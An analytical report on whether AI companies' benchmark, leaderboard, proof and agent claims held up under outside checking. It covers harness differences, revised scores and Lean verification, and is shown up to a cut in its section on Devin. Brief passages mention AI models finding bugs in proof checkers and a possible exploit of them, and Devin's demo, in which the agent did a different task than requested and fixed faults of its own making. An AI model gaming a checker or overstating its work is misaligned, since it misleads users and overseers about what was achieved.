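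LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the effect lower, at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. It adds that the bias shrinks as new votes arrive, because the selection doesn't affect later votes. This reasoning is sound. If a model enters with 2,000 votes and then collects 2,000 more, the bias in its overall score roughly halves. LMArena also objects that the paper's boost of more than 100 points came from a simulation in which the researchers chose the amount of scatter themselves.

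However, fresh votes only correct for luck. They could not have corrected Maverick's ranking, because the voters were judging a model that Meta had tailored to their tastes and did not release.

The two sides also disagreed about training on LMArena's data. Singh and colleagues trained models on increasing shares of it and saw gains of up to 112% on Arena-Hard. LMArena pointed out that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a language model, so the experiment did not measure the effect on human votes. Singh and colleagues replied in the paper's poster that Arena-Hard scores correlate highly with scores from human votes. The experiment makes it plausible that models overfit to the leaderboard, but it does not show by how much.

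LMArena defended the fairness of its policy on private tests, saying that the policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, which competes with Meta and whose research arm employs several of the paper's authors. But it accepted some of the criticism and promised to mark retired models clearly. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the resulting score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

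### Reflection 70B

The September 2024 dispute over Reflection 70B was closer to a simple failure to reproduce a score. Matt Shumer, head of the writing-software company HyperWrite, announced the model as the best openly available one. He described it as a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B trained to detect and correct its own mistakes. Its announced scores included 89.9% on MMLU and 79.7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems.

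Anyone could download the model, so outsiders could test it without relying on the company's servers. Artificial Analysis found that the downloaded version did about as well on MMLU as the older Llama 3 70B, and worse than Llama 3.1 70B, its supposed base model. Shumer said that the upload had gone wrong and gave some testers access to a version on a private server. That version did better, but the testers could not see which model was answering. Some users suspected that it was Anthropic's Claude. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, denied this.

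Shumer apologised within days for getting ahead of himself. In October 2024 Chaudhary published his own review, which traced part of the overstatement to a bug in the scoring code. His corrected score on MATH was about 70%, and the score on the school arithmetic test GSM-8K fell from 99.2% to about 95%. These were again the developers' own figures, so they could not settle why outsiders had got such poor results from the first download. Releasing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) let testers raise the alarm within days, whereas nobody could ever re-run the o3 preview.

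### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it claimed that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the American licensing test for lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of candidates. Outside collaborators in law had run the exam, and GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, comfortably above the pass mark in every state that uses this exam.

In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) reproduced the result on the multiple-choice half of the exam but questioned how the collaborators had graded the essays. His main objection was to the percentile, which seemed to be based on candidates who took the exam in February. Many of them had already failed in July, and February candidates score well below candidates in general.

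GPT-4's estimated percentile on the bar exam depended heavily on the comparison group. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 would rank at about the 62nd percentile overall among first-time test-takers, and at about the 42nd on the essays. Among those who passed, it would rank at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

OpenAI's result mostly held up, but its "top 10%" interpretation did not. GPT-4 would still have passed the bar exam if its score was right. However, "top 10%" suggested that it was better than most new lawyers. An exact re-run of the exam would not have exposed this problem, because the error was in the choice of people to compare GPT-4 with. GPT-4 also ranked lowest on the essays, which are closer to legal work than the multiple-choice questions are. OpenAI's later models are much stronger, so the re-analysis is now useful mainly as a warning about percentiles.

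### Legal research tools

Companies that sell legal databases added AI assistants in 2023 and 2024. These tools search the database for relevant documents, then have a language model write an answer from them. The method should reduce hallucination, in which a model states false things as fact, and the sellers advertised it that way. LexisNexis promised that the linked citations in its Lexis+ AI tool were completely free of hallucination. Thomson Reuters said its tools avoided the problem by relying on trusted legal content.

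Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested these promises in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They wrote more than 200 legal questions, fixed their analysis plan in advance and marked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or if a source it cited did not support it. Some questions contained a false premise. One asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented in the case that legalised same-sex marriage nationwide, although she had joined the majority.

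Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated in about 17% of answers, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool did so in about 33%. GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated in about 43%, so searching for documents did help. With 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval around 17% runs from about 12% to 22%, well above zero.

The companies disputed what these rates meant. LexisNexis replied that it had promised only that the linked citations were genuine, not that the answers would be perfect. On that narrow reading the study did not disprove the claim, since an answer can cite a real case that does not support it. A lawyer who relied on the advertisement would still have been misled about how much checking the answers needed. Thomson Reuters objected that an early version of the study had tested Practical Law when Westlaw was the right tool for such questions. The researchers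 had asked for access to the Westlaw tool but got it only after the objection, and it did worse than Practical Law. Thomson Reuters also said its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers typically ask.

That last point has some merit, because the researchers deliberately included difficult and misleading questions, so their rates may be higher than what an average user would see. But even by the company's own figure, about one answer in ten is inaccurate, and the tests behind that figure were not public.

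### The cases compared

The gaps below are in different units, so their sizes are not comparable from row to row.

| Claim | Outside result | Gap | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 solves 25.2% of FrontierMath (2024) | About 10% for the released model | About 15 points | Less computation, a different model and probably a weaker harness |
| o3-mini solves over 32% of FrontierMath with Python (2025) | 11% | About 21 points | Probably OpenAI's internal harness |
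| o3 preview scores 75.7% and 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 (2024), measured by ARC Prize | 41% and 53% for the released model | About 23 to 47 points | OpenAI released a different model with less computation |
| Llama 4 Maverick ranks 2nd on LMArena (2025) | 32nd for the released model | 30 places | Meta entered a variant customised for voters |
| Reflection 70B scores 89.9% on MMLU and 79.7% on MATH (2024) | On MMLU, about level with the older Llama 3 70B | About 10 points on MATH by the developers' own correction | A bug in the scoring code explains part of it |
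| GPT-4 is in the top 10% on the bar exam (2023) | About the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates | About 28 percentiles | Comparison with a group that included many repeat candidates |
| Lexis+ AI's linked citations are free of hallucination (2023–24) | Hallucinations in about 17% of answers | About 17 points if the promise covers whole answers | The promise covered only whether the citations were genuine |

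## Did claims of new mathematics stand up?

Anyone with enough mathematical training can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, whereas outsiders could not re-run the o3 preview on FrontierMath. The amount of computation used to produce a proof also doesn't affect whether it is correct. Since mid-2025, most of the proofs that companies have vouched for and outsiders have checked have been correct, including solutions to some of the most famous open problems. The best-known failure came early and had little to do with mathematical errors.

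### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation. "Open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a published solution, and GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers he had missed. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicised the results, acknowledged that the model had found only existing solutions.

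The mistake was claiming that the proofs were new, so checking whether they were valid would not have exposed it. Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it is not evidence that a model can solve problems that mathematicians could not.

People can misjudge novelty too. *Formalization of Erdős problems* mentions that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, solved Problem 987 and had a computer check his proof, but didn't know that Erdős had already solved it. Tao had still worked out a proof himself, whereas GPT-5 had only looked up existing solutions.

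Weil's claim was false when he made it, but a similar claim would have been true within a year. The website of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, lists proofs of previously open Erdős problems by people and AI together in its news for January 2026. In May OpenAI announced that a model had settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a "somewhat famous" problem.

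### Proofs marked by experts

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school pupils, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced, two days apart, that their models had each solved five problems and scored 35 out of 42, just enough for a gold medal.

OpenAI asked three former Olympiad medallists to mark its model's proofs and agree on the scores. Google had the contest's own coordinators mark its answers, so only Google had an independent score. OpenAI's lack of one mattered less than it would have for a benchmark, because the company published the proofs and anyone could mark them again. Even for officially marked answers, the organisers said they could not verify how much computation a company had used or whether people had helped the model.

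Olympiad problems are new to the contestants, but the people who set them already know the answers and design them to be solvable in a few hours. First Proof, an exercise from February 2026, came closer to research. Eleven mathematicians posted ten questions that had come up in their own work. They had solved all ten but not published the solutions, which they kept encrypted for about a week. This made it much harder to mistake an answer found in the literature for a new one, as had happened with the Erdős problems.

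OpenAI at first thought six of its model's ten solutions were probably correct, but dropped one after comments from the organisers and other mathematicians, leaving five. It also said its staff had sometimes encouraged the model to retry promising approaches. Google reported that most of the experts it consulted had accepted six of the ten solutions from its research agent, Aletheia, although they disagreed about one of the six. There was no official tally, so both totals depend partly on each company's own account of what experts thought.

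OpenAI's abandoned solution shows a weakness of relying on experts to mark proofs. A wrong proof can look right to competent readers for days, and few specialists can judge a given research problem.

### What a proof checker verifies

A proof checker removes much of this uncertainty. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking and accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the results it has already accepted.

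The kernel could contain a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. The usual safeguard is to run a proof through several checkers written by different programmers, since these are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to.

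Even with a perfect kernel, people would still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, so a formula copied carelessly from a paper may mean something else. People would also have to check for added axioms, since a proof can assume its own conclusion as an axiom. Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem.

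Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but it can't determine whether the result is new. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Anthropic's Claude agents wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a community project to do the same, compiled Anthropic's code himself, without needing access to the model. But mathematicians had known since the 1990s that the theorem was true, and Buzzard said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

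A proof checker such as Lean also cannot divide the credit between people and machines. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven Millennium problems, each with a $1 million prize. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI wrote out its results fully in Lean. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about his progress with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and about his dealings with OpenAI. Buckmaster and Alpöge's work built on a programme that two other mathematicians had started. Lean can confirm the theorem, but a dispute over whose ideas led to it has to be settled from records and testimony.

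### OpenAI's October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection from the release, includes topics ranging from faster matrix multiplication to the number of colours needed to colour a plane. It also quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without a Lean proof "could have issues".

Some claims stood up, but OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error the day after it released 722 manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on it. By October 8 OpenAI had also revised more than a dozen papers, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report by The Verge.

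Three of the 722 papers (0.4%) are known to contain an error, but the true share could be higher because specialists will need years to read the rest. None of the three came with Lean code, but this is weak evidence for Lean's value, since all three share the same error and more than half of the release had no Lean code either. A better reason to trust the formal proofs is that Lean's kernel checks every step.

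A paper can come with Lean code that does not check its main result. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Buzzard's Lean project, puts the share of papers with some Lean code at around 45%. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mastodon, the post adds that about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, have code that does not even state the paper's main theorem. In one paper OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader in a hurry could easily assume so because it was published alongside the papers.

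The post also explains the tests that AI-generated Lean code should pass before anyone relies on it. By mid-November, nobody had applied them systematically to the October release.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The next major result got much closer scrutiny. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. It implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. He published 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper.

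The proof passed its checks within about a day. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified four things:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it.
- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had reported the same result.
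- The theorem that Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including two that come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker went through the entire proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran his checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but this is very unlikely to have affected the outcome because other people also compiled the proof.

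By contrast, mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Williams notes that Masullo had shared the draft with colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement. The other proof is much longer, but machine checking made it quicker to verify.

Verification in Lean did not make the proof readable. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). A week before the announcement, Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, had objected that trusting Lean is basically an appeal to authority. He writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes Lean-verified results but does not count himself as knowing them until he has studied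 the arguments. His objection is serious if the aim of mathematics is understanding, but it matters less for judging a capability claim, which requires only that the theorem be true.

Claude's share of the work is harder to establish. In MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he steered the search, first to an easier version of the problem and then to a setting where he might be able to combine two ideas. He says a key suggestion near the end came from Claude. His account supports the claim that an expert and Claude can prove the Riemann hypothesis together, but it does not show that Claude could have done so for a user who knew less mathematics.

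### The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

In six papers dated December 4, 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture said that any smooth four-dimensional space with the topology of a sphere is also smoothly equivalent to the ordinary sphere. The papers construct "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary one under continuous deformations but not under smooth ones.

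The papers give two proofs by different methods, and only one has a Lean version. Morrison, who helped invent a tool that the other proof uses, has started a public project to write that proof in Lean as well (Morrison 2026, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*).

The Lean proof establishes that at least one exotic sphere exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. It does not cover the papers' other results, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres. *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had not run the Lean checks when it added the files to its public collection. Outsiders could run them, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) cites a separate build report in which Lean accepted the central theorem.

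### From a correct proof to a capable model

Claims that came with a proof have held up better than claims that came only with a number. Unlike o3's FrontierMath score, a theorem means the same thing whichever model the company later releases. A forecaster might therefore discount a self-reported score, but should not discount a theorem that outsiders have checked in Lean. Forecasters have lately underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Williams reports that skilled forecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

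However, a proof shows only that a model succeeded once, not how often it succeeds. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems before the October release, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). The 372 problems in the release are about 9% of that. Some of the papers report only partial progress, so the rate of full solutions is probably lower. The rate would also change if the problems were easier or harder.

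OpenAI also self-reported the number of attempts and other facts about how the model worked. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation at the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, but nobody can confirm these figures from the proofs, and outsiders can't repeat the runs without the model.

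Most of the work that companies advertise their models for can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof. A legal memo or a travel booking can follow every written rule and still be wrong for the client. Williams raises the possibility that models which solve the hardest problems in mathematics will still struggle to plan a wedding, and success at proving theorems doesn't rule that out.

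## When the company's score and the outside score differ, which is right?

Two testers can publish different scores for the same model and both be right, because a score depends on test conditions that the benchmark's name doesn't specify. In September 2026, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the private games of its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

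### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The benchmark, which ARC Prize describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small turn-based games. On each turn the model receives a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and replies with one action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it must work out both by playing. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so knowledge from outside the game helps little.

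Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games and keeps another 55 for its own competition.

A model earns more credit for finishing a level in fewer actions. If the median person who finished the level needed h actions and the model needed a, the model scores

(h / a)²

for that level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all the games. A score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that the model solved 62.7% of the games.

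To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. This has little effect on scores, because a model that finished any later would earn less than 4% for that level. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can reason privately before each move, but only its visible reply carries over to the next turn, so that reply has to include anything the model will need later. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own memory features. These keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shorten long conversations through "compaction", which works like a summary.

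ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Gap (points) | Cost, Standard (thousands of dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 | 41 | 19 |
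| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 | 50 | 23 |

At maximum effort, changing the harness raises the score by 36 points, from 62.7% to 98.6%. The 99.9% comes from the high setting. The extra 1.3 points may well be luck, since ARC Prize runs each setting only once.

Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 in the Provider Adapter, partly because scores there are so close to 100% that they have almost no room to improve. Even so, Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter did far better than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

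Astra also scored lower in the Standard harness at low effort (17.5%) than with reasoning switched off (35.2%). ARC Prize doesn't explain this. One possibility is that a model with reasoning switched off works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model at low effort uses hidden reasoning, which is lost after every move. If so, the Standard score depends heavily on how well a model records useful information in its visible replies. Chance may also have contributed, since each setting was run only once.

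The higher scores did not require more computation. The Provider Adapter was cheaper at every setting, and when Astra solved the same game at the same effort in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter. The o3 preview, by contrast, needed far more computation to reach its higher score on ARC-AGI-1.

Newer models show the same pattern. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, scored 70.3% in the Standard harness and 100% with the Provider Adapter, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness with 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably with the Provider Adapter, which would put it behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Which company comes first therefore depends on the harness. So does how well the test can still distinguish the three models,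 which are 31 points apart in the Standard harness and less than 3 points apart with the Provider Adapter.

### The dispute over the model's memory

OpenAI had raised the problem before Astra came out. Its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, although it had solved open problems in mathematics and could finish a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blames much of the low score on the official harness. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again on each turn from a record of its moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. If each cell of the grid takes at least one character, that leaves room for at most

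175,000 / (64 × 64) ≈ 42

grids. Some levels take a person about 50 actions, so the model could lose sight of the start of a level before reaching the end.

OpenAI then ran Sol on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, the settings it uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming product. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI doesn't give a separate score for each setting, so it is unclear which mattered more.

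ARC Prize gives little weight to scores on its public games, because developers can study those games and build a harness around them. To demonstrate the problem, it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves. But OpenAI tested the same model on the same games both times, so familiarity with the games probably doesn't explain the rise from 13.3% to 38.3%.

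The result is much weaker evidence that Sol was better than Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score is from the semi-private games, on which Sol had done worse than on the public ones. If the two settings had multiplied Sol's semi-private score by the same factor as its public score, it would have reached about 22%, well below Opus 5's.

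ARC Prize argues for a shared minimal interface mainly because it allows a fair comparison between companies. It also wants to measure the model's general ability, not the skill of the people who built the harness. Its early tests supported this concern, since the hand-built harness with which Opus 4.6 nearly solved one game did not help it on another. ARC Prize adds that the Standard harness supplies all the information a player needs, and that a truly general AI should be able to manage with it.

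François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted part of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general-purpose settings that are open to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. The Decoder also raises the possibility that ARC Prize reached Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered, in which case using the same procedure would not have given both companies' models equal conditions.

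Astra's results five weeks later support OpenAI's claim that memory matters. ARC Prize ran the tests itself on private games, and retained reasoning and compaction still made a large difference. The Provider Adapter harness is also arguably closer to the conditions under which people set the human baseline, since they could remember their earlier thoughts. In that harness, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

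But lost memory can't fully explain Sol's poor score. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, eight times Sol's score, so a better model could overcome most of the difficulty by taking notes. ARC Prize now reports both the Standard and Provider Adapter scores. The Standard score is the better guide for choosing between models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter score is more useful to a developer who will use OpenAI's recommended settings.

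### Why 99.9% and 7.8% do not belong side by side

OpenAI's launch table lists Astra at 99.9% and Sol at 7.8%. According to a footnote, OpenAI ran Astra in its own harness, with two settings changed to match real-world use. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the 92-point difference reflects better memory as well as a better model.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes this objection and admits that the news site's own launch coverage used the mixed comparison. In the Standard harness, Astra leads Sol by 62.7% to 7.8%, or about 55 points, which is still an enormous improvement for two months. The other fair comparison would use the Provider Adapter for both models, but the closest available figure for Sol is OpenAI's own 38.3% on the public games.

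The same mixture of harnesses can mislead anyone who plots progress from ARC Prize's results page. One column lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July, 99.95% for GPT-6 in September and 100.00% for GPT-6.2 in November, with no harness labels. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* does explain that a result may come from either harness.

### The figures OpenAI changed after the Astra launch

A company's own score can also change within hours. OpenAI published its Astra announcement on September 3, 2026, withdrew it, and republished it the same afternoon with different scores. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies for Fortune in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. The last column below combines her findings with a later version of OpenAI's post.

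| Score | First version | Changed to | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, internal hallucination test (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same test | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83%, then 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, internal version of the hacking test ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
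| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

The changes to Astra's hallucination rate and to the other models' mathematics scores made Astra look better, but OpenAI reversed all of them. Astra's coding score remained 0.2 points higher. The changes to HealthBench Professional, a medical test, helped Anthropic, and OpenAI kept them.

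OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. The noise explanation is plausible for FrontierMath. Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so Fable 5.1's scores correspond to 36, 32, 34 and 36 correct answers. If two thirds of the variance comes from randomness in the answers, as in Miller's worked example, two single runs on a test that small could differ by 13 points by chance alone.

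The explanation is harder to assess for the hallucination rate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that Astra's system card, the technical document released with the model, omits the number of items in that test. Forlini says re-running tests under different conditions to raise a score is a known practice in the industry, and Reuel and Hardy said it is quick to do and helps companies' marketing. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes, because the model version and test settings often change in the last days before a launch. He wants companies to say what they changed whenever they revise a score.

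OpenAI's explanations of Sol's ExploitBench scores show why such a record would help. The company told Fortune that the 11.5% reflected a reasoning level that customers could not buy, which suggests that 5.5% is the fairer number. But in a footnote now in its post, OpenAI calls the 5.5% an artefact of a 300-turn limit that real customers would not face, which suggests that 11.5% is fairer.

OpenAI also changed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score before publication, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.9% in the published post. The two figures match ARC Prize's Provider Adapter scores at maximum and high effort, respectively, so OpenAI probably just switched to the better run, as its practice is to report the best score at any effort.

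### Kimi's 50% and 29.4%

People often cite Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as a case of an inflated score. MindStudio's *What Is Benchmark Gaming in AI?* reports that Moonshot claimed 50% on Humanity's Last Exam and that independent testing found 29.4%. The exam has about 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects. On a test of that size, chance would explain a gap of less than 3 points, so the two runs must have differed in some other way.

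MindStudio, which sells a tool for building on many companies' models, doesn't link to a source for either number or name the independent tester. It calls the case well documented but says nobody has publicly confirmed the cause. The possible causes it lists include different prompts, contamination, and tools or extended thinking that only Moonshot used.

A difference in tools could explain the 20-point gap. The test is easier for a model that can search the web or run code, so OpenAI labels the scores in its own table "w/ tools." The testers may also have run different models, because "Kimi K2" is a family that includes Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2 0905 Instruct, both of which Epoch AI has tested. Without the original records, we can't confirm either explanation or rule it out, so the gap is not good evidence that Moonshot exaggerated.

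### What to rule out before calling a claim inflated

The order below matters because differences near the top change what the test measures. A margin of error means little until those match.

1. Model version. Testers may have run different models under one name, as happened with o3. In OpenAI's launch table, the Claude Fable scores on the hacking test ExploitGym actually come from Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards.
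2. Question set. Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones in the same harness. Even the test's makers can be unclear about which set is harder. The paper calls the public games easier, while the current testing policy from ARC Prize calls them harder.
3. Tools. ARC Prize gives models no extra tools by default. When it let Astra run code in a separate experiment, Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planners for individual games.
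4. Harness. This includes the interface through which the tester reaches the model. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified just from using its newer interface.
5. Computation. Limits on tokens, time and turns matter as well as reasoning effort. ARC Prize's written policy caps a run at $10,000, but all twelve of Astra's runs cost more than that.
6. Number of attempts. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, repeated every game that scored below 80 with the stronger Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score. They disclosed this, but a single run by either model could have scored lower.
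7. Grader. OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 to mark Claude's answers on HealthBench Professional. Another grader might have been stricter or more lenient, or might have treated refusals differently.
8. Chance. Compare the remaining gap with the margin of error for both runs, including the luck in a company's single best run.

If a gap survives all eight checks, inflation becomes a reasonable explanation, although test cheating in one of the runs could also produce it.

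## Did AI agents do the work their launches promised?

Companies advertise agents by the jobs they can finish, such as fixing a bug in a program or ordering something online. Outside testers usually check these claims by giving the agents new tasks. They have found that launch scores were often accurate for the tasks they were based on but did not reliably predict how well the agents would do other work. A few claims were wrong. Newer models have since closed some of the gaps between claimed and tested performance.

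### Devin, the "AI software engineer"

The start-up Cognition announced its coding agent Devin in March 2024. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) wrote that Devin could plan and carry out engineering tasks requiring thousands of decisions. Cognition supported this claim with a benchmark score and several videos.

Cognition's Devin scored 13.86% on the original SWE-bench, which, like SWE-bench Verified, uses automatic tests to check an agent's repairs to real software. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) counts 79 fixes in 570 attempts, far above the previous best for an agent working without hints. The Decoder's *Cognition unveils AI powered software developer Devin for better programming* pointed out that the comparison left out newer models such as Claude 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, but the published score did show that Devin failed about six times in seven.

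The videos gave a more favorable picture. In one, Devin appeared to complete a paid job from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the job advertisement. The client had asked for instructions for running an image-recognition model on a rented server. Devin instead ran the model, and some of the faults it fixed were in files it had written.

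Devin went on general sale in December 2024, and staff at the research company Answer.AI spent a month using it. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) lists the 20 tasks they tried:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Successes | Inconclusive | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
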